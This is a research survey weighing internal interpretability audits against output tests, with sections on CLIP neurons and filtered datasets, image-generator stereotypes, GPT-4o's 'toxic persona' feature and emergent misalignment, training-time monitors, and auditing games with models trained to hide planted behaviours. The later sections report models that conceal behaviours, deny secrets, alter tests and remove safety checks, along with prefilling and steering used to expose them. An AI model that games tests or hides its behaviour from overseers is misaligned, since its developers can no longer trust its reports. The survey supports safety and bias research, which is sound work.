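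### Search tools and data filters

The pornography neuron did help outsiders infer what was in CLIP's training data. OpenAI has never released the 400 million pictures and captions on which it trained CLIP, so nobody else could check them for pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, instead looked up neuron 1543 of RN50x4 on a public website where OpenAI displays its models' neurons. The pictures and text that activated it most were plainly sexual, and the researchers took this as indirect evidence that the training data contained similar material. It is probably the neuron that Goh and colleagues labelled, since the text that best matches it is nearly identical. The inference was not very surprising, because OpenAI had already described the data as unfiltered, but it was specific and would have been difficult to draw from CLIP's answers alone.

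Birhane and colleagues mainly studied LAION-400M, a public collection of about 414 million pictures with captions. Its makers gathered the pairs from the web and kept only those that CLIP scored at 0.3 or higher for similarity. They also offered a search tool that used CLIP to find pictures matching a query. In September 2021, harmless searches such as "Asian", "Nigerian", "aunty" and "Latina" returned pictures from pornographic websites.

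To find out whether the problem came from the search tool or the collection, the researchers looked for sexual terms in the captions and web addresses of matching entries. Such terms appeared in 34.1% of 34,516 entries containing "desi" (a word for South Asians), 28.2% of those containing "Latina" and 16.4% of those containing "nun". The list of terms included "hot" and "adult", so some of these matches must be false alarms. CLIP had a neuron for pornography, and the collection's makers had derived a warning flag for sexual content from the model. The flag marked only 164 of the 11,782 "desi" entries with sexual terms as unsafe, so CLIP was evidently not a reliable filter for pornography.

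Using CLIP as a filter can also favour offensive captions. Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The caption calling her an astronaut scored 0.28, and LAION's filter would have discarded it. The caption calling her a "smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit" scored 0.31 and would have passed. They blame CLIP's gender bias, but the second caption also mentions the smile and the jumpsuit, which are visible in the picture and may also have raised its score.

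#### Whom the filter leaves out

In *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), Hong, Kohno and colleagues tested such a filter systematically. They took 12.8 million captioned pictures from DataComp, another public collection, and kept the 30% with the highest CLIP scores, as DataComp's makers had done. They then compared how often the filter kept material about different groups.

The filter rejected captions containing words such as "lesbian", "gay" or "transgender" much more often than captions mentioning other identities. Among pictures of a single face, there were 42.1% more of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards. The filter discarded pictures of women over 20 more often than pictures of men of the same age, but among children and teenagers it discarded pictures of males more often. By race, it discarded pictures of Asian people most often and pictures of Black people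 least often. Captions in English and other Western European languages passed the filter more often than the rest, as did pictures from Western countries' websites.

Hong and colleagues had to guess people's gender and age with commercial software, and their race with CLIP itself. They also caution that pictures of different groups may come from different sources. If a website's captions are poor, CLIP may reject its pictures for that reason alone.

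The filter kept fewer pictures on LGBTQ+ subjects, which is awkward for anyone who wants to predict harm from neurons. Because CLIP has an LGBT neuron, one would naturally guess that it is good at matching such pictures with their captions, and that the filter would therefore keep more of them.

Developers later used CLIP-filtered data to train image generators with tens of millions of users, although OpenAI's documentation for CLIP had ruled out any deployed use. LAION's larger successor collection, LAION-5B, which was also filtered with CLIP, went offline in December 2023 after a researcher identified thousands of images of child sexual abuse in it.

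### Image generators

VQGAN-CLIP, an early image generator, repeatedly adjusts a picture to increase the similarity CLIP computes between it and the user's request. Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, uses only the text half of a CLIP model to interpret the request, and was trained on part of LAION-5B. It contains none of the neurons that Goh and colleagues studied, which belong to the image half of other versions of CLIP. If Stable Diffusion links Muslims to terrorism, the link must come from CLIP's text half, the pictures in LAION-5B, or both.

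Stable Diffusion does seem to link violence with particular religious and ethnic groups. *Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2022) summarises an earlier study in which the model responded to "terrorist" and "thug" with pictures showing stereotypical features of Muslims and African Americans. Carefully rewording the request did not fully solve the problem. *Language Agents for Detecting Implicit Stereotypes in Text-to-image Models at Scale* (2023) tested a wider set of generators and found that requests involving violence often produced images of African, Latino or Muslim people.

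Later versions of Stable Diffusion have other stereotypes. According to *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (2024), Stable Diffusion XL mostly depicts Middle Eastern men with beards and brown skin and Middle Eastern women in traditional dress, and it associates cleaners and security guards with Black people. *Hidden Bias in the Machine* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 and a newer generator, Flux-1, set most images of weddings, holidays and funerals in the West.

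Current image generators still reduce religions to a few symbols. In *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (August 2026), they gave a Christian character a cross, a Jewish character a kippah and a Mormon character a white shirt and tie. CLIP's religion neurons also respond to symbols, but this similarity is weak evidence of a link, since any model trained on captioned pictures would probably learn the same ones. It is also unclear whether these generators use CLIP.

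Wolfe, Yang and colleagues gave VQGAN-CLIP and Stable Diffusion neutral prompts that specified only a girl or boy and an age from 12 to 18, and made 100 pictures for each. An automatic classifier judged up to 73% of VQGAN-CLIP's pictures of girls sexualised, and up to 42% of Stable Diffusion's. The figure for boys never exceeded 9%. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the pictures by hand, all for age 18, and both flagged more of them as sexualised than the classifier had.

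Users of Lensa, a photo-editing app built on CLIP, encountered the same problem. The app caused public outrage by sexualising pictures of women and girls but not of men. This is the clearest case of a bias reaching people outside a laboratory.

### Matching the neurons to the later findings

The table compares the links that OpenAI's researchers reported with what others observed.

| What the neurons suggested | What tests of outputs found | Match |
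| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark-skinned people and gorillas | CLIP gave 14.4% of Black people a non-human label | Confirmed, by a test as early as the neuron study |
| Islam and terrorism | Stable Diffusion drew "terrorist" with stereotypically Muslim features | Confirmed, in a system without these neurons |
| The Middle East and terrorism | CLIP gave Middle Eastern people crime labels less often than white people | Not found, though "terrorist" was not a label |
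| Pornography | Sexualised pictures of girls; female professionals linked to sex | Partly: the neuron had no reported link to women |
| Less detail for Africa than for the West | CLIP filters favour Western languages and websites | Partly: training on English captions would suggest the same |
| LGBT symbols and feeling "accepted" | CLIP filters drop captions with LGBTQ+ words more often | Not tested; the harm found was a different one |
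| Latin America and illegal immigration | No test of this link in these studies | Not tested |
| Overweight people and "confident" | No test of this link in these studies | Not tested |
| Mental illness and feeling "stressed" or "mad" | No test of this link in these studies | Not tested |

*Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) nearly tested the link between body weight and confidence. It compared 43 CLIP models' impressions of faces with people's on 34 attributes, including weight, "attractive", "smug" and "dominant", but not "confident".

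Broader tests are consistent with the neuron study but do not confirm any particular link. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes a 2023 study of 14 groups defined by religion, nationality, disability or sexual orientation. That study concluded that CLIP can reproduce harmful stereotypes about a wide range of people. Goh and colleagues had found neurons related to all four subjects, but someone could have listed the same subjects from a discrimination law without looking inside CLIP.

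The tests also found harms that no neuron had revealed, including the crime labels for young people, the white default, the failure to recognise emotions in partly clothed women, and the exclusion of older women from filtered data. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that CLIP's social judgements of Black women's faces change with age and expression in a unique pattern. Goh and colleagues reported separate neurons for gender and for regions, and someone reading neurons one at a time could easily miss a problem that arises only from a combination of the two.

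### How much a match proves

Even the two confirmed matches are weak evidence that a neuron can predict later harm, because the training data could have produced both. A model trained on captions linking Muslims to terrorism may develop a neuron for that link and also make biased choices, without the neuron causing them. *Vision Language Models Performing Zero Shot Tasks Exhibit Disparities Between Gender Groups* (Hall, 2023) found that CLIP's gender gaps parallel the biases in word2vec, a much older model trained only on text. An auditor could therefore have foreseen some of CLIP's problems by examining word2vec instead. Training data do not fully explain a model's biases, though, since some of Stable Diffusion XL's are more severe than those in the images it was trained on.

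A language model was also known to link Muslims with terrorism before anyone published CLIP's neurons. In January 2021, *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models* reported an output test in which the language model GPT-3 completed the analogy "Audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to ..." with "terrorism" 23% of the time. Readers of that study had reason to test CLIP for the same link.

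Later researchers' choice of tests probably also makes the neurons seem both better and worse predictors than they were. Researchers tend to test stereotypes that people already worry about, so a neuron that matches a famous stereotype has a good chance of being "confirmed". The neuron study had the most to add on less familiar associations, but researchers have tested those least. For example, nobody seems to have followed up the link between body weight and confidence.

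A bias in CLIP does not always carry over to systems built on it. *From Global to Local* (2025) connected each of several versions of CLIP to a language model and trained the combinations to caption pictures and answer questions about them. After training, the systems' internal representations became similar regardless of which version they started from, which weakened any effect of the original model's bias. The study also found that a CLIP model's measured bias depends on the pictures used in the test.

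A search engine or filter that uses CLIP's similarity scores directly has no such training stage, so biases in those scores pass straight into its results. An audit of CLIP should therefore predict more about LAION's search tool than about a chatbot trained to use CLIP as its image encoder.

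## Signals that appear inside a model but not in its outputs

The case for internal audits would be stronger than the one CLIP provides if they revealed problems in models whose outputs look clean. Clean outputs can mislead, since hiring models have looked fair until researchers made the prompts more realistic, and models may behave differently when they detect signs of a test. Several recent studies describe a signal inside a model that the usual output test missed. How useful such a signal is depends on whether it points to something the model would do, and whether a better output test would have found the same thing.

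### People whose gender is hidden

In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested four open models that answer questions about pictures: LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and two versions of Qwen-VL. They showed the models more than 800 pictures of people at work, covering 15 occupations, in which the person's gender is impossible to tell. Some showed faceless figures, for example. An image generator made the pictures, and a person checked each one and discarded any with visible signs of gender.

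When asked to describe what the person was doing, the Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender. LLaVA sometimes did, and usually called the person a man. It did so for 80% of delivery drivers and 57% of cleaners. A tester who asked only for descriptions would have passed three of the four models.

To look inside, the researchers used the fact that these models cut a picture into patches and process each patch as a token, alongside the words. They took a patch's activations at some layer, converted them into the space where the model represents text, and found the nearest words in a balanced list of male and female terms such as "husband" and "mother". The score for patch t at layer ℓ is

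LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) Σ gᵢ

where the sum runs over the k nearest words, and gᵢ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. The researchers used k = 20, so a patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores 0.4. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of its patches that lean most strongly either way. Pictures without people scored about zero, and shuffling the male and female labels removed 98% of the signal, so the score does seem to measure gender.

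For firefighters and construction workers, the score leaned male from the first layers to the last. For nurses and makeup artists, it became strongly female about three-quarters of the way through the network, then weakened but stayed female. For florists, hairdressers, preschool teachers and babysitters, it leaned female in the middle layers and then moved sharply toward male, in several cases ending on the male side.

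The researchers also asked the models a blunter question: "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?"

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce | "Male" answers, lowest to highest of the four models | Association in the middle layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighter | 5% | 100% | Male |
| Florist | 66% | 82–88% | Female |
| Cleaner | 86% | 98% | Male |
| Nurse | 87% | 33–58% | Female |
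| Hairdresser | 92% | 88–97% | Female |
| Babysitter | 93% | 72–97% | Female |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 12–40% | Female |

For babysitters, the middle layers lean female, but the models answered "male" for 81% of the pictures on average. An auditor who relied only on the middle layers would have predicted the wrong answer. Reading the final layer would have given a prediction closer to the models' actual answers, but the auditor would have needed to know in advance which layer to use.

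The first output test missed the models' bias toward guessing "male", but a blunt one-sentence question exposed it, and anyone who can use the models can ask that question. When the researchers asked one Qwen model to explain its guess about a florist, it wrote that flower shops are "typically associated with women" but still guessed "male".

#### What the internal reading added

Reading the model's internals is more useful for explaining the male default. Marin-Llobet and colleagues found a milder form of the same pattern in a version of Qwen2-VL that had not been trained to follow instructions, so this training seems to strengthen the default but not create it. When they gave the model an occupation's name without a picture, the female association grew stronger towards the output, so the fading is specific to pictures.

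The female association in the middle layers pushes Qwen2-VL towards answering "female", but for most occupations something in the later layers outweighs it. Removing a gender direction from one middle layer cut the share of nurses the model called female from 65% to 30%, and of preschool teachers from 60% to 40%. Adding a female direction raised the share of "female" answers from about 22% to 100% across three occupations, while a random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. These tests used only 20 to 30 pictures per occupation, but the effects are large.

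The researchers are most concerned about products that use the model's internal representations directly instead of its answers. An image search engine or screening tool may do this, and would then inherit the female association and not the male default. In a preliminary check, about 70–80% of the reference pictures closest to the ambiguous florists and preschool teachers showed women. But the women in the reference pictures were in indoor service settings and the men were doing physical work outdoors, so the matches may reflect the setting.

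If the result holds, the same model could treat a babysitter as a man in a chatbot and as a woman in a search engine, so which measurement to trust would depend on the product that uses the model.

### Words a model has been told to avoid

A model can avoid mentioning a subject when told to, yet still represent it internally. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B to avoid particular concepts and used probes to check whether its activations still contained them. They discarded every answer that mentioned the forbidden concept. In the remaining answers, the probes still detected the concept far more strongly than when the prompt was unrelated to it.

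This is partly unsurprising, since an instruction not to mention knives contains the word "knives". But the effect also appeared when the prompt described the concept without naming it, so the presence of the word can't fully explain it. At the last token, however, the signal from a directly forbidden concept peaked in the first few layers and then faded. Average attention to the words for a concept was also slightly lower when the prompt forbade the concept than when it simply mentioned it, although attention was higher in a few parts of the network.

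An employer who tells a model to ignore race should therefore not expect race to disappear from the model's activations. But finding race there with a probe would be little evidence that the model disobeyed, because the probe would probably find it either way. Ramnauth and Scassellati also report that the forbidden concept still influenced the wording of the answers. They measured this with an output test that compared the meaning of the answers with the concept.

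### A "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

The best-known case of a warning sign inside a model comes from OpenAI. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it praise Nazis and give dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect by training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and looked for its cause inside the model.

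They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, then compared each retrained model with the original:

1. They ran both models on 44 prompts known to draw out the misbehaviour, and recorded each feature's average activation.
2. They ranked the features by how much they had risen.
3. They steered with the top 1,000 and kept those that made the original model misbehave without reducing it to nonsense. They then checked that turning these features down made the retrained models behave better.
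4. They read the passages that most activated the ten features with the strongest effect.

The strongest feature had ranked tenth in the second step. It responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) gives the examples of a Nazi war criminal, a scheming character in a story and a misogynist. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the other features concern sarcasm. The researchers think that GPT-4o learned such characters from its original training text, and that training on bad advice strengthens them because a malicious character is more likely to give such advice.

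In the main comparison, the toxic persona feature rose more in every model that misbehaved than in any that did not. The researchers then varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. Misbehaviour appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. The feature had already risen substantially when only 5% of the examples (300) were bad and the misbehaviour score was still 0%. Based on such results, OpenAI hopes to develop an "early warning system" for use during training.

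#### What a score of zero can hide

A misalignment score of 0% may reflect the test more than the model. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted something illegal or unethical, and their grader was stricter than the one in the original study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that low overall rates of this kind can hide substantial shifts in individual behaviours. In Wang and colleagues' wider set of tests, a measure of insecure code rose above its normal level before the other measures did.

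*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the prompt can reveal misalignment that standard questions miss. The researchers trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. On eight standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With this instruction, 22.3% of answers were misaligned in models trained on 20% insecure code, and even 5% insecure code produced some misbehaviour.

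The trigger doesn't have to look technical. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest was normal recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead.

These results make it more plausible that the feature's rise at 5% was a correct warning, because a model trained on so little bad data can behave badly in the right context. They also show that an output test can find the problem. But the testers had to know what the bad data looked like to write the right question, and a developer who knew that would probably have removed the data. An internal signal that appears without the trigger would therefore be an advantage.

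Nobody has yet confirmed that advantage. Dubiński and colleagues did not measure the toxic persona feature, and they diluted the insecure code with conversation, whereas Wang and colleagues diluted theirs with correct code. The early rise in the feature and the hidden misbehaviour were therefore found in different models.

#### A model that learned to cheat

Wang and colleagues also report a case where the warning and the later evidence come from the same model. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tasks, such as altering the tests that check the code. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misbehaviour test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a version trained on honest solutions.

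Other tests showed that the cheating model had become worse. It more often gave confident answers that required tools it did not have, removed safety checks that stood in the way of a goal, and invented facts about events after its training. The internal signal had correctly indicated a problem that the main output test missed. But the tests that identified the problem were also output tests. The researchers ran them because they suspected that cheating might have subtler effects, and they do not say that the feature prompted the tests.

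The toxic persona feature can also be relatively inactive when a model's answers get worse. When the researchers trained GPT-4o on answers written by people, some versions gave incoherent answers, and the grader marked a number of these as misaligned. The feature was not very active in these models. The researchers reasonably think this is a different effect from emergent misalignment, but a developer who monitored only this feature would have received no warning.

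### Finding the feature without knowing the misbehaviour

The researchers already knew what they were looking for. They ranked the features on prompts chosen to draw out the misbehaviour, then kept the features that caused it. An auditor before release would have neither those prompts nor a known behaviour to steer for. Wang and colleagues accept this limitation and call their study a "relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They add that the retraining was brief and narrow, so the relevant change was likely to be among the most prominent ones.

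The researchers partly answered this objection by repeating the ranking using only examples from nine bad training sets, without the 44 prompts. The toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million, and the three main sarcasm features came 45th, 47th and 73rd. All four were in the top 100, and an auditor could easily read 100 labels. However, two of the ten important features did not reach the top 1,000, and the researchers did not test whether someone who didn't know the misbehaviour could pick out the important features from such a list.

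Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, show how hard it could be to find the features that cause misbehaviour. They repeated the comparison in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and examined the 200 features that had risen most. Most had no obvious connection to misbehaviour and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. From the labels, they chose about 30 candidates per model, of which 20% caused misbehaviour when turned up. How much a feature had risen did not predict how strongly it affected behaviour, so an auditor could not use that ranking to decide which features to test first.

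Choosing features by their labels did help. In three of the models, the chosen features produced misaligned answers 2.2% to 4.6% of the time on average at their best usable strength, compared with 0.2% or less for features picked at random from the same 200. But Vetter and colleagues knew from earlier work to look for labels about jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), manipulation and sarcasm. Few people would have guessed that sarcasm was a warning sign. An auditor looking for an unfamiliar bias against a religious group would not know which labels to look for.

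*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on the phenomenon itself, reporting that emergent misalignment depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. Its models seemed to recover after only a few good examples, but much of this was due to the length of the responses. Once the lengths matched, the models could be made to misbehave and recover repeatedly. The study also found "only limited evidence for stable internal signatures", which makes it harder to build a general detector around one feature.

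### Watching the internals during training

An alarm based on several directions has worked better. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits in four open models: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. They found each trait's direction by subtraction, using instructions to show the trait or its opposite.

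Every ten training steps, they ran the model on 115 neutral prompts and measured how far it had moved along each direction,

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

where h̄ₖ is the average activation at step k, h̄₀ is the average before training, and d is the direction for the trait. A statistical model learned from four training sets to turn the seven numbers into a predicted rate of misbehaviour. The researchers then tested it on three other training sets and counted a saved version of a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned.

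The monitor missed about four of the 217 dangerous versions (1.8%) and wrongly flagged about five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). In 20 of the 24 training runs that became dangerous, it gave its first warning by the time the output test crossed 6%. The false alarm rate may make the monitor look better than it is, because one of the three training sets turned out to be harmless and barely changed the models. In a separate experiment, harmless training did change the activations substantially, but the full set of seven numbers still distinguished it from dangerous training.

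This is good evidence that checking a model's internals can replace some output tests while using fewer resources. The experiment could not show that the monitor detects problems the output test misses, because Nghiem and colleagues built it to reproduce the output score and judged it against that same score. They recommend using the monitor to decide when to run a full output test, and warn that a new model or training method may require recalibration. None of the seven traits concerns race, gender or religion. The closest equivalent for social bias is Jeliński and colleagues' three-minute comparison of a model with its earlier version, which they also validated against output tests.

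### Predicting behaviour before training

A developer could gain even more time by predicting a bias from the data before training a model on it. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried this on data that looks harmless but gives a model odd preferences. People and language models had screened the data for any visible connection to those preferences. One set contains nothing obviously related to pandas, yet after training on it, a model names the panda as its favourite animal much more often.

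The method is a form of steering. The researchers run the untrained model on the n training examples, take the activations hᵢ at the last token of each one, and average them:

h = (1/n) Σ hᵢ

They then add this average to the model's activations a while it answers test questions,

ã = a + αh

where α sets the strength. If the model now names the panda more often, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect. The table gives the results for the open model Qwen3-14B.

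| Share of answers naming | Before training | After training | Predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are close. For Reagan, the method predicts the right direction but almost none of the effect's size, and for New York it predicts a small rise when the actual result was a sharp fall. Still, searching the data for keywords and having GPT-4o judge the data predicted no bias, so the activations contained information that a reader of the data would have missed.

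The accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers tried steering strengths between 0 and 8 and used the best result as the prediction. A developer who has not yet trained the model couldn't choose a strength this way, because they would have no true figure to compare the predictions with. In another experiment, the researchers predicted how often a model would give unsafe answers after training on ordinary instructions. Training raised the true rate from 40.75% to 44.85%. The prediction was 46.9% at strength 1, 52.1% at strength 2, and 1.1% at strength 3, where the steering was so strong that the model's text collapsed.

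The method took about 450 seconds for the panda data, compared with about 2,500 seconds (42 minutes) for training the model. Training a model of this size is quick enough that a cautious developer could train a trial copy and test it instead. The time saved would matter more for a larger model, or for someone comparing hundreds of datasets.

A more basic limit is that an auditor still has to think of asking about pandas, or about Muslims, because the prediction comes from asking a steered model questions and counting its answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues also used training sets containing only examples that carry the bias, and left mixtures with normal data for future work. In practice, harmful examples are likely to be a small part of a much larger dataset.

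### Concepts erased from image generators

Developers sometimes try to remove a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, from a trained image generator. They usually check the result by requesting the concept and looking at the pictures. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) examined whether a concept can remain in the model after it stops appearing in the pictures. The study covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts in an older version of Stable Diffusion.

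For about a fifth of the requests, the supposedly erased concept still appeared in the picture, so ordinary output testing was enough to detect it. When the concept did not appear, the researchers audited the models' internals and found that many models could still produce it under some conditions. This was true of nearly all combinations of method and concept involving everyday objects or nudity, but only about a third of those involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos.

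These proportions probably overestimate what the models retained. The researchers ran two versions of the audit and counted a combination if either succeeded. The automatic detector that judged the pictures also sometimes accepted the texture of a cat's fur without a cat. In a follow-up on one combination, with new pictures and a procedure fixed in advance, the concept returned in 7 of 48 attempts, compared with none of 48 in the control. The difference is real, but it falls short of the study's threshold for success.

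The audit also uses information from the original model, so a concept that reappears may have come partly from the audit. Shi and colleagues say that the amount of information left in the edited models is unresolved. Their result shows that clean pictures don't prove that a concept was removed, but it doesn't establish that the concept was there all along.

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers may only need its pictures to be clean under a wide range of requests. A company that publishes a model's weights has more reason to care about signals that appear inside the model but not in its outputs, because people who download the model can alter it, and nobody can test every alteration in advance.

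## Direct comparisons of internal tools and output tests

An auditor with a limited budget has to choose between internal tools and more output testing. The best guide would be trials in which investigators use different tools on the same models and someone counts what they find. Whoever does the counting has to know what there is to find, so researchers usually plant a behaviour. They train a model to do something odd and to hide it, then see whether investigators who haven't been told about the behaviour can discover it.

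Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a well-known game of this kind in 2025. They gave a model the aim of earning high training scores in ways its developers had not intended, and trained it to conceal that aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the aim. In another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. Neither game helps much in choosing a tool, because teams differ in skill and luck as well as equipment, and nobody can rerun a game with players who know the answer.

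### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which they could restart from scratch as often as they liked. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some copies on conversations that demonstrate it and others on invented documents that describe it. They then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

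The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. Five of the tools used the model's internals:

- an SAE
- the logit lens, which translates activations from a middle layer into the words they already point towards
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- two kinds of steering

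Most of the black-box tools changed how the investigator prompted the model. The investigator could prefill the model's answer by writing its opening words and letting the model continue. It could also have the model write the user's next message, or drop the chat format and have the model continue raw text. Each of these three tools also had a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model wrote a varied batch of inputs and returned all the results together.

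The investigator made ten guesses after writing 25,000 tokens, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for every model and set-up.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
| --- | --- |
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
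| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The internal tools helped only with models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, raising the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models trained on conversations and given the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. For models given the stronger training, the internal tools lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit in any group.

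SAEs did help in individual cases. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. In one such model, the investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE's features led it to consider AI governance. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with either scaffolded prefilling or text completion.

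The comparison in AuditBench favored the scaffolded tools. Tool output did not count toward the 25,000-token limit, so these tools provided a lot of extra testing within it. The investigator could also give them a hint about what to look for. The SAE tool read activations on 50 generic prompts, and a feature that matters only in conversations about one religion might never be active on those. AuditBench is therefore good evidence about these particular tools, but weaker evidence about what someone could learn from a model's activations with well-chosen prompts.

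The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms, which would matter to a company deciding whether to delay a release. Every model had a planted behaviour, and up to nine of the ten guesses could be wrong without penalty.

### Why good evidence may not help

Some tools reliably turned up relevant evidence and still didn't improve the investigator's results. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap.

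The investigator often barely used the tool. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When it used prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding made such a difference because it did the work that the investigator had neglected.

A tool can also mislead an investigator. Models steered towards honesty often claimed to have faults they did not have, and the investigator then spent its time on these false claims. The investigator questioned the model only about a third as often when it had Petri's summaries to read. In half of those runs, it tested ideas taken from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself, which it almost never considered on its own.

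An investigator with accurate evidence can still miss a hidden behavior by failing to form the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was closely related to this hidden behavior, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it. An auditor who sees a feature for Islam in a hiring model would likewise have to form the right hypothesis about what the model does with it.

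These problems are not limited to internal tools. The investigator also misread Petri's plain descriptions of an increasingly enthusiastic model and reported sycophancy. Haiku 4.5 is also much weaker than the best models now available, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

### A model that hides what it knows about the user

A planted secret can also concern a protected trait. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained some versions of Gemma 2 9B to answer every question as though the user were a woman, and others as though the user were a man. They trained all of them to deny knowing the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the gender from a single exchange.

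When the model refused to reveal its secret, prefilling worked better than the internal tools, with success rates above 90%. In prefilling, the tester starts the answer with words like "My secret is:" and the model completes the sentence. The logit lens and SAEs also improved guesses about the secret, even though a refusal contains no information about it. The same tools gave no benefit on the original model, so the signal came from the planted knowledge.

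Cywiński and colleagues explain the difference by noting that a model can refuse a question without representing the answer internally. The user's gender may not be active in the model during a refusal, so a tool could fail to detect it. Internal readings therefore depend on the input, just as output tests do.

Some of these methods are only loosely "black-box". Cywiński and colleagues count having the model complete a user's message as non-standard access, and an outside auditor with an ordinary account may not have it. In practice, both these output tests and internal tools may require privileged access.

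### Reading the topic instead of the decision

Finding the concept was enough in the gender experiment, but to find bias, an auditor also has to know whether the concept affects a decision. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models based on Gemma-2-2B. Each model had learned a hidden rule for making a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to buy a car, from one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. An investigator saw ten of the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

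Zhong and colleagues wanted to avoid crediting a tool for something that a tester could learn by asking. They therefore trained some models to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. They also proved a limit on what a tool can add:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here D is the set of decisions already seen, V is the model's explanation, W is the tool's output, and Y is the model's decision on a new input X. Acc is the best accuracy possible with the information in the brackets. I is the amount of information W adds about Y when the investigator already has D, V and X. If the tool only repeats what is visible in the transcript, I and the gain in accuracy are both zero. A yes-or-no answer contains at most 0.69 units of information, and a tool that supplies 0.02 units can raise accuracy by no more than 10 percentage points.

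| What the investigator had | Model gives no explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Plus the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plus SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Plus relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |

Relevance patching, like other gradient-based methods, estimates how much a small change in part of the input would change the output. It was the most useful internal tool in all three settings. The SAE tool was no better than having no tool.

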